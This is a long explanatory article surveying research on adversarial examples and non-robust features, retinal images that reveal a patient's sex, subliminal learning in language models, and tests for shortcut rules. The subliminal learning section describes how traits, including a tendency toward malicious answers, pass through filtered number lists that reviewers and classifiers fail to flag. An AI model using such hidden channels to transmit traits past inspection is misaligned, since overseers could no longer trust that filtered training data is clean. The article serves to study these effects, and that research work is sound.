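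The random-label result somewhat overstates how much networks learn from patterns people cannot see. Altering a picture toward "frog" could make it very slightly greener, and green is a feature people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the randomly labeled images, it classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. After training on the images with shifted labels, it classified only 6.8% correctly, so visible features can't explain the shifted-label result. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted labels partly to address this problem.

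### Bugs as well as features

A network can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy. He relabeled the training images with its answers and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that the relabeling experiment indirectly copies the first network, because that network's answers carry information about what it has learned.

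Ilyas and colleagues accept that something like copying happens, but point out that a network can pass on only what it has learned. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often have green backgrounds, a new network can learn from that mistake to associate green backgrounds with frogs. This reply seems right to me, but incomplete.

In the random-label experiment, the labels were chosen at random, so anything the new network learned about the first one must have come from the pixels.

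Some adversarial examples are malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on the usual alterations classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, while one trained on the alterations that fooled a single network classified only 2.5% correctly.

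Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, and they took Nakkiran's result as support for their account. On that account, alterations fool many networks when they exploit patterns in the data, so a new network should learn nothing from alterations that fool only one network. The result also counts against copying as a full explanation, because the new network didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs even though Nakkiran's labels matched the first network's answers almost perfectly.

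*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both findings and estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. The networks reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones, but 11.3% and 7.8% when the alterations were designed not to fool other networks. The researchers then attacked one network and measured how much the altered images changed the answers of four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. When each color value could change by at most one brightness level, 64% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other four. With a limit of eight levels, that share fell to 0.2%.

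The smallest successful alterations therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, while slightly larger ones exploit patterns that several networks share. Alterations that exploit one network's quirks are also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recolored the images, the attacked network returned to the right answer for 86% of the alterations designed to fool it alone, but for under 5% of the ordinary ones.

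### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks did clearly better than chance on all five. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing would get 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing would get 50%. These figures average the accuracy over the classes, so each class counts equally. Mouton and colleagues didn't try shifted labels, so faint visible features could account for part of these results, as they did on CIFAR-10.

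They also used robust training, which makes small harmful changes to the images during training and penalizes the network when its answers change. This discourages it from relying on non-robust features. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on shifted data, in this case images with added noise, blur, compression or changes in contrast. The two sets with the largest effects were PathMNIST and OctMNIST, which contains scans of the retina:

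| Training | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, shifted | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five sets, robust training lowered scores on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised scores on shifted data by 8 to 33 points for every set except the chest X-rays. Non-robust features helped when new images came from the same source and looked the same, but relying on them hurt performance when the images changed.

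The size of the gain is less certain. Mouton and colleagues didn't train the standard networks on noisy or blurred images, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. They also used artificial changes to images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so moving a network to another hospital could have a different effect.

### What the patterns might be

Patterns that predict the label may still be useful only for certain kinds of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images that contained the robust features of a trained network and another that contained its non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on these images in four ways. One was the usual training with labels, and the other three used tasks without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier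 could identify the class of an image from what each network had learned.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the non-robust features gave 65% of the normal accuracy when the network had learned from labels, but only 14% when it had learned to remove noise. The robust features gave 88% and 86%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training and are not truly useful.

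That conclusion depends on their definition, under which a feature is truly useful only if it works for every type of training. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting labels. The results are good evidence that the training task affects which patterns a network learns, but they don't contradict the finding that the patterns predict the class.

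Another possible cause is overlap between features inside the network. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activity, and it can represent more features than it has units as long as only a few are active at a time. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "cat", but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. The combined change would look like noise to people, since the 100 features may be unrelated.

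Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and robust training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether robust training affects superposition, and only indirectly, by measuring how accurately a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robustly trained versions, which suggests less superposition.

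Superposition is compatible with much of what Ilyas and colleagues claim. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial alterations contain mixtures of useful features, which would explain why a new network can learn from them. If so, some of the patterns that people can't see may be mixtures of features that people could recognize one at a time. However, none of Gorton and Lewis's main experiments tests this by training on relabeled images.

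One geometric explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network is that the network accepts a very wide range of images as members of each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started with random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural photographs of a class varied in only about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every other image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Among 18 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones tended to have sets with fewer dimensions.

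This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between networks and people. Natural photographs are only some of the pictures people would call cats, and a cat photograph with faint noise in any of the 3,072 directions still looks like a cat. The geometry alone also doesn't explain why a network trained on wrong labels classifies ordinary photographs correctly.

### What people can see, and when the patterns mislead

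People can detect some of the patterns that fool a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them. The paper suggests that people miss other patterns either because human eyesight isn't sharp enough or because people can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

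Robust training brings networks closer to human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who altered photographs to fool robustly trained networks. The alterations were larger than in ordinary attacks, but still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. They also changed what people thought the pictures showed, while random alterations of the same size had no effect.

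Non-robust features can also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and robustly trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the main comparisons, only the robust network was right on 4.3% to 5.0% of them. In one comparison, the standard network classified 31.8% of these photographs correctly after their finest detail was removed.

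Some of this recovery would happen anyway, because the standard network started with no correct answers on these photographs and any change could only improve its score. Many of them were probably close calls. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, and a similar number of new ones replaced them. The opposite case was also more common. In the main comparison, only the standard network was right on 10.0% of all photographs, compared with 4.3% for only the robust one. Fine detail seems to help standard networks more often than it misleads them on ordinary photographs.

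### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

Unaltered photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contain patterns of this kind. Doctors have examined retinas since the middle of the 19th century without knowing of any visible sign of a patient's sex. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. Given one randomly chosen woman and one randomly chosen man, the network gives the woman the more "female" score 97% of the time.

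*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists some explanations that eye specialists proposed. Most concerned anatomy, such as the thickness of the optic nerve or the shape of the blood vessels, but one joking suggestion was that the network had detected traces of mascara.

Yamashita's team in Japan started with features that people can measure. In a 2020 study of 111 retinal photographs, mostly of people in their twenties, they predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy by combining the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the angles and paths of blood vessels, and the color of the retina near the disc. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the center of vision, and a greener color around the disc.

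*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding figure for people over 40 as 80.4%, using 42 measurements from 1,653 eyes. The paper calls both figures accuracies, but other researchers report the first as an AUC, and the second is probably one too. In the 2026 study, men scored 0.35 on average and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups. If the scores follow bell curves, these values would give an AUC of about 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74%.

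Dieck and colleagues trained a network to classify sex from retinal images, and it was right 82.9% of the time. They then used it to test several ideas about which features it relied on. One idea was that it detected a patchwork in women's retinas. Most women have two X chromosomes, only one of which is active in each cell, so different patches of cells can use different genes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and no such patchwork, but the network classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it couldn't have been relying on the patchwork.

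The researchers then covered small parts of each photograph with a gray square to see where this changed the network's answer most. The area around the optic disc mattered in about 80% of 120 photographs, and the center of the macula, the region for sharp central vision, in about half. The researchers marked the position and size of both areas in 15,000 photographs, but men and women overlapped too much for these to explain how the network told them apart. They noticed a difference in the angles between blood vessels near the disc only after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently.

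Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online to find out whether people could use this clue. They explained the angle, gave participants 50 practice photographs with the answers, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and eye specialists did no better than others. The best scored about 70%, but luck could explain this. If everyone had exactly a 54% chance of being right on each photograph, we would expect three or four of the 210 to score 70% or more.

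Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested whether a network could still predict sex from photographs taken elsewhere. These doctors trained the network without writing any code, using 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. It was right on 86.5% of later Biobank photographs, but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The Moorfields photographs were taken with a different camera, and the patients were older and often had eye disease.

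Disease seems to explain most of the drop. At Moorfields, the network was right for 85.4% of patients with a healthy fovea, the small pit at the center of the macula, and for 69.4% of those whose fovea was damaged. If it had relied on a cue found only in the Biobank's cameras or procedures, it would probably have done worse on the healthy eyes. The network was also right on 77.0% of 714 Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too unclear to assess, so it doesn't need all the detail that a doctor would want.

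A network could also infer a patient's sex from signs of age or illness if the men and women in a dataset differ in them. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues addressed this by selecting 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, with men and women matched for age, ethnicity, severity of the damage and blood sugar. Two versions of their network still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The women were 1.7 years older on average, but that difference alone would give an AUC of only about 0.55.

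Heat maps of the image regions that influenced these networks highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently. They present this as a hypothesis because the maps don't show which features within those regions the networks used.

The matched networks did worse than the earlier ones, but they were also trained on far fewer photographs. AUCs rise from about 0.73 with 3,300 training photographs to 0.93 with 174,000 and 0.97 with 1.8 million. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different people, but the rise fits a rule that combines many weak clues. Yamashita's team reached 0.78 with 111 photographs because they had already chosen what to measure.

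People can now state part of the rule that networks use to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Named measurements, such as the vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, give an AUC of roughly 0.8, compared with 0.97 for the best network. Using the rule by eye is much harder. Delavari and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that eye specialists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from these photographs. Participants in the online quiz had learned what to look for, but their average advantage over guessing was about an eighth of the network's.

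### Synapses

Researchers have had somewhat more success describing what a network uses in images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which of six chemical messengers a fruit fly's synapse releases, using electron microscope images. It was right for 87% of individual synapses, although people generally can't tell most of these types apart by eye. The researchers then used a second network to alter images just enough to change the predicted messenger. By comparing the images before and after, they found small but consistent differences in the synapses' structure, which they could describe in words.

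## Signals in training data that only a related model picks up

Non-robust features in photographs help many different networks, although people can't see them. Other signals in training data strongly affect a model closely related to the one that produced the data, but have little or no effect on most other models. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026.

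### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves owls. This version is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
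4. They take the original model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it (train it further) to give the teacher's answers. This version is the student.
5. They ask the student in 50 different ways to name its favorite animal.

The student names owls more often than the original model does. As a control, the researchers train another student on numbers from the original model without the owl prompt, and its preferences barely change. Numbers from teachers with other favorite animals usually have almost no effect either. Cloud and colleagues find similar transfer when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait is a tendency to give harmful answers.

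Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outside researchers can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and confirmed the general result. In a version with politicians, students whose teacher had a prompt to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with about 0.06% for students trained on ordinary numbers.

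A student can learn part of a rule without seeing any examples of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a small network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of this rule. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from its responses. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned to answer with four numbers, but did no better than always guessing the average.

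### Looking for the trait in the data

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to examine the data and also put samples of it into a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Van der Weijden's team trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher model's lists from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, and the team concluded that the two kinds can't be meaningfully separated.

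Comparing whole datasets would probably show a difference that single lists do not. If the classifier's slight advantage is real and its scores are normally distributed, the two datasets' average scores over 10,000 lists would differ by about ten standard errors. Someone could then tell that the datasets differ, but not that the difference has anything to do with pandas.

Part of the signal can be simply how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted the first numbers in a teacher's answers and made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. Earlier researchers had shuffled numbers across a teacher's answers and found that this removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano,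 Qwen and Gemma. The signal therefore seems to lie mostly in the numbers' frequencies in some models and mostly in their order or context in others.

In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests and a filter removes every visible reference to the trait. This data can affect unrelated models too. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that both people and language models can often identify the trait by reading the answers. Phantom transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from faint hints.

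### Why a shared starting point matters

The theoretical argument applies when the teacher is made by adding a small change Δ to the student's starting weights. Let J(x) be the table of rates at which each output on input x changes with each weight.

1. On any input x, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ.
2. To reduce the squared difference, gradient descent changes the student's weights by d = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η sets the size of the step and ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns.
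3. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is d · Δ = η |J(x)Δ|². This is never negative, so the student moves partly toward the teacher, unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for x.
4. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that made it name owls more often, the student's step also makes it name owls more often, or at least no less.

Training on examples that have nothing to do with owls can change a model's score for owls. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its output for number questions is u + v, and its score for owls is u. Raising u to 0.1 in a teacher copy of this model also raises the teacher's number output to 0.1. A student copy that learns to match this output by gradient descent changes both weights equally, to 0.05, so its owl score rises by 0.05. An unrelated model might also output u + v for number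 questions but have an owl score of −v. The same training would lower its owl score by 0.05.

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that recognize handwritten digits and have extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns to recognize digits, and a student with the same starting weights then copies only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although its training includes no digits or labels, the student recognizes digits clearly better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that shared starting weights were essential in this setting.

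The guarantee covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that in later steps the student can match the teacher's outputs by moving in directions unrelated to the trait. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to many steps and found that part of the helpful term remains, alongside other terms that could be positive or negative. The owl experiment also doesn't quite fit the argument, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

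### How closely related the models must be

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested the role of shared origins in more detail, using models that shared their initial random weights, their original training data, both or neither. In the table, "data" means the order in which the same texts appeared in training for Pythia, and the texts themselves for OLMo. The first figure in each cell is the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was. The second is the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

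| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97%, +35.3 | 86%, +9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47%, +6.0 | 37%, +2.1 |
| Data only | 16%, +1.9 | 48%, +3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, +0.8 | 37%, +2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger within the same model, but chance can't explain the weaker transfer in the other rows. The digit networks' strict requirement therefore doesn't apply to language models. Sharing only the initial random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, so having the same weights when fine-tuning begins seems to matter most.

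Transfer between different models happened much more easily when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, appearing in 26 of 30 pairs. But much of this transfer is not very hidden, because those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When the researchers left the names out of training between two Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger.

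### From numbers to owls

Some explanations place the signal in particular tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Zur and colleagues proposed that some animals and numbers are coupled inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that transfer still occurs without such tokens. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favorite animals would choose different numbers. Excluding these positions from training mostly removes the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

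That locates the signal but doesn't explain why learning it would make a model prefer owls. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one trait's data affected 30 related traits, such as colors or cities. Scores based on coupled tokens predicted these effects poorly, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44. A measure based on the model's activations, the values it computes internally, predicted them better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81.

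Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations. This change is a steering vector, a fixed set of values that alters a model's behavior when added to its activations. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the numbers it generated no longer passed on the trait, but adding the vector without any prompt was enough to pass it on. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed over half of the effect.

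This account helps connect the owl experiment to the theory, since adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing some constants in the network. It also explains some failures. The vector couldn't make Qwen prefer four of the 16 animals that Blank's team tested, and preferences for those four didn't transfer.

But a single vector doesn't explain everything. Hadley and Gultepe found the expected shift in students of teachers steered with a vector, but not in students of prompted teachers, even though those students picked up their teachers' preferences at least as well. They used different models and measured the shift differently, so the disagreement is unresolved. For the random network's rule, Dubiński and colleagues optimized a steering vector directly. It matched the student on inputs from the usual range, but outside that range it accounted for only 11% of the variation, compared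 with the student's 29%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the effect builds up during training. They scored each number list by how much more probable the trait prompt makes it. The scores correlated only weakly with the lists' immediate effects on the student (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 training steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85, which Liu's team interprets as many small effects adding up. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the later figures use averages over ten groups of lists, and averaging reduces noise.

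An intervention provides better evidence. Penalizing movement in the trait's direction cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. The account works less well for Llama, Meta's open model, where students trained on high-scoring lists gave malicious answers about as often as those trained on low-scoring ones. The account also assumes the link between the numbers and the trait without explaining it.

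### An artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank determines how many independent directions it can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

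However, they used the same learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also produced strong transfer with 500,000 lists, so LoRA isn't necessary, but it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Tang's team also saw transfer without LoRA when they trained all of Pythia's weights with plain SGD, which contradicts Blank's claim that the effect needs a more elaborate form of gradient descent.

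Feng's team suggests that the reason is a preference for simple solutions. Memorizing takes more capacity with each new list, whereas a single change, such as a liking for cats, makes all the lists slightly more predictable. In line with this, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect on high-rank students than two passes over 25,800. The idea doesn't explain why a change as simple as a liking for cats would help predict numbers.

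### How brittle the effect is

Nief also found that the effect depends on context, and this finding doesn't rest on the disputed comparison of ranks. In one experiment, a student trained and tested with a system prompt that called the model Qwen named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without that prompt at the test, it named them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt raised the highest rate to 75.8%.

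Transfer also depends on the model and the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral. In Qwen, numbers from a teacher that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name that animal. The student may also acquire a related trait. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher whose favorite color was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of their 900 cases.

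*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in all eight of the new fine-tuning tasks it covers. Transfer seems to be common across different kinds of data, but its strength and even its direction are hard to predict.

### A rule in the data or a match with the learner

The teacher's numbers come from a slightly different distribution than ordinary numbers, and anyone with enough lists could detect the difference. But the lists contain no questions about animals, so they don't determine how to answer such questions. The student's weights connect the distribution of the numbers to its answers about animals.

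Hadley and Gultepe tested whether that connection reflects meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that much of the connection is accidental.

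People can still put some of the connections into words. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favorite animal scored. The student's preferences moved slightly toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 experiments. The judges favored syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, which a person might notice. They also favored larger or smaller numbers depending on their animal, but this had nothing to do with the animals' real sizes. Judges built on a different model favored other strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

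*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that researchers with access to the right model can recover a trait by searching for a prompt that accounts for the data. The model's weights thus work like a codebook for the lists. The link between the numbers and owls depends on both the data and the learner, so people who have only the lists could study them indefinitely without any reason to think of owls. In sparse parity, by contrast, enough examples determine the hidden positions for anyone who considers rules of that kind.

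## Testing from outside whether the intended rule is used

Researchers usually test a trained network on labeled examples held back from training. These examples resemble the training data, and two different rules can score equally well on them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung have a thin drain in their chest as treatment, and a network can learn to look for the drain. It still scores well on other X-rays from the same collection, because they show drains too, but it does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcuts" for such rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

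Researchers can find out more without looking inside the network if they choose the test inputs carefully.

### Conflict sets

Suppose a spurious cue gives the same label as the intended rule on 95% of the data. A network that uses only the cue scores 95% on an ordinary test. On a conflict set, where the cue always gives the wrong label, the same network scores 0%.

| Network | Ordinary test | Conflict set |
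|---|---|---|
| Uses the rule | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the rule, but slips on a random 5% of inputs | 95% | 95% |
| Uses the cue | 95% | 0% |
| Uses the rule on a random half of inputs and the cue on the rest | 97.5% | 50% |

A network that follows the cue half the time gets the second-highest score on the ordinary test. The test also can't distinguish a network that makes occasional mistakes in applying the rule from one that doesn't use it at all.

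A conflict set can be small. A network with a 5% error rate on conflict items would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting 60 in a row right. Sixty items without an error therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%. One error among the 60 raises that bound to about 7.7%. An ordinary test of 1,200 examples would already contain about 60 conflict items, so it is often enough to count those items separately.

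The bound applies only to new items from the same source, and only to the suspected cue. A network that ignores this cue and uses another can still pass.

One way to make a conflict set is to filter existing data. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers sorted restaurant reviews into 4,038 for training and 4,279 counter-examples for testing. In the training set, every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. But real text also contains other cues. If reviews that mention ambiance tend to be longer, length also predicts the label in training and fails in the conflict set, so a low score doesn't show whether the model used ambiance or length.

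Researchers have more control when they can build the test themselves. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, agents could miss it and carry on to the end of the level. Agents were less likely to do this when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. An agent heading for the end can also run into the coin by accident, so reaching the coin is weaker evidence of which rule the agent uses than missing it is.

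For language models, the conflict can be between the prompt and what the model has memorized. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) describes mathematics problems in which the prompt changes the order of operations, so that addition comes before multiplication. Under this rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. Because more than two answers are possible, a wrong answer can also help show why the model failed. A model that answers 14 has probably used the memorized rule, while one that answers 17 has just miscalculated.

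### Holding out a combination

A network can fail on a conflict set because the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature. It can also fail because it labels new objects by their overall resemblance to the training examples, which psychologists call exemplar-based generalization. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts a method from psychology to separate these causes.

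In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape doesn't matter. Learners train under one of three conditions, then have to name a green circle, which isn't in any of the training sets.

| Condition | Training examples | Answer by color alone | Answer by overall resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond "dax", purple circle "fep" | dax | Tie |
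| Zero shot | Green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep" | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep", purple circle "fep" | dax | Tie |

Under cue conflict, color and shape predict the names equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. In the other two conditions, the diamonds show that shape alone can't determine the name. These two conditions differ only in that learners with partial exposure have also seen a purple circle. This shouldn't affect a learner that uses only color, but it could lead a learner that goes by resemblance to call the green circle "fep".

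The method gives two scores:

feature preference = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar tendency = accuracy with zero shot − accuracy with partial exposure

A feature preference of −0.5 means the learner always follows the irrelevant feature, and +0.5 means it always follows the intended one. An exemplar tendency of zero indicates that the learner uses a simple rule.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on film reviews. The intended feature was whether a review was positive, and the irrelevant one was whether it contained the word "film", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Under cue conflict, a recurrent network got 19.7% of the held-out combination right, a feature preference of −0.3, which means the word was easier to learn than the sentiment. The network got 84% right when "film" never appeared in training, but only 30.1% when the word appeared in training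 reviews of the opposite sentiment. The difference, 0.54, is the exemplar tendency.

The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. A small image network recognized 75% of blond men as men when its training photographs included no blond people. Adding photographs of blond women reduced this to 60%, although the network could have labeled those photographs correctly without changing its rule.

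The effect also depends on the mix of feature combinations in the training set, not just on how strongly the two features are correlated. Dasgupta and colleagues made other training sets with the same correlation as partial exposure (0.58) but a different mix of combinations, and accuracy on the held-out combination stayed much closer to the zero-shot level.

The method needs examples of every combination and labels for both features, so it works only for cues that somebody has already identified. A high exemplar tendency doesn't mean that a network's rule conflicts with its data. "Fep if purple or round" fits every example under partial exposure, although it is a longer rule than "fep if purple".

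### Changing one thing

Another approach is to edit one factor in an input and keep everything else the same. If the factor is part of the intended rule, the answer should change when the rule requires it, and otherwise it should stay the same.

*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) reports a test with 150 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair differed in exactly one condition, such as whether a value had crossed a threshold, and this difference reversed the correct action. A model that ignores the condition gives the same answer to both situations, so it can't get both right. A model that picks randomly between two actions gets both right a quarter of the time. The original model got both right in 30% of pairs. After training on other pairs of this kind, it got both right in 98.7%, even though the rules in the test were new to it.

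The paper does not call this rule-following. The edits changed the facts of the situation but not the rule the model had to apply, so the model might have learned which facts usually reverse a decision without using the rule. A better test would keep the situation the same and change only the rule.

An edit can also change more than intended. Removing an object from a photograph may leave a smudge, and a network that reacts to the smudge will appear to react to the object. Placebo edits, which alter the input in a similar way but leave the suspected factor alone, help detect this. If they also change the answers, the editing itself is having an effect. The benchmark in *Bad Genius* (2026) has documents with five planted cues, including short filenames and early positions in search results, that help a program find the relevant document without reading it. The researchers checked their construction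 with five edits that neutralize the cues and five placebos.

### Shape or texture?

The best-known conflict set has led to a long dispute. In 2019, Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often classified the images by texture, while people more often classified them by shape.

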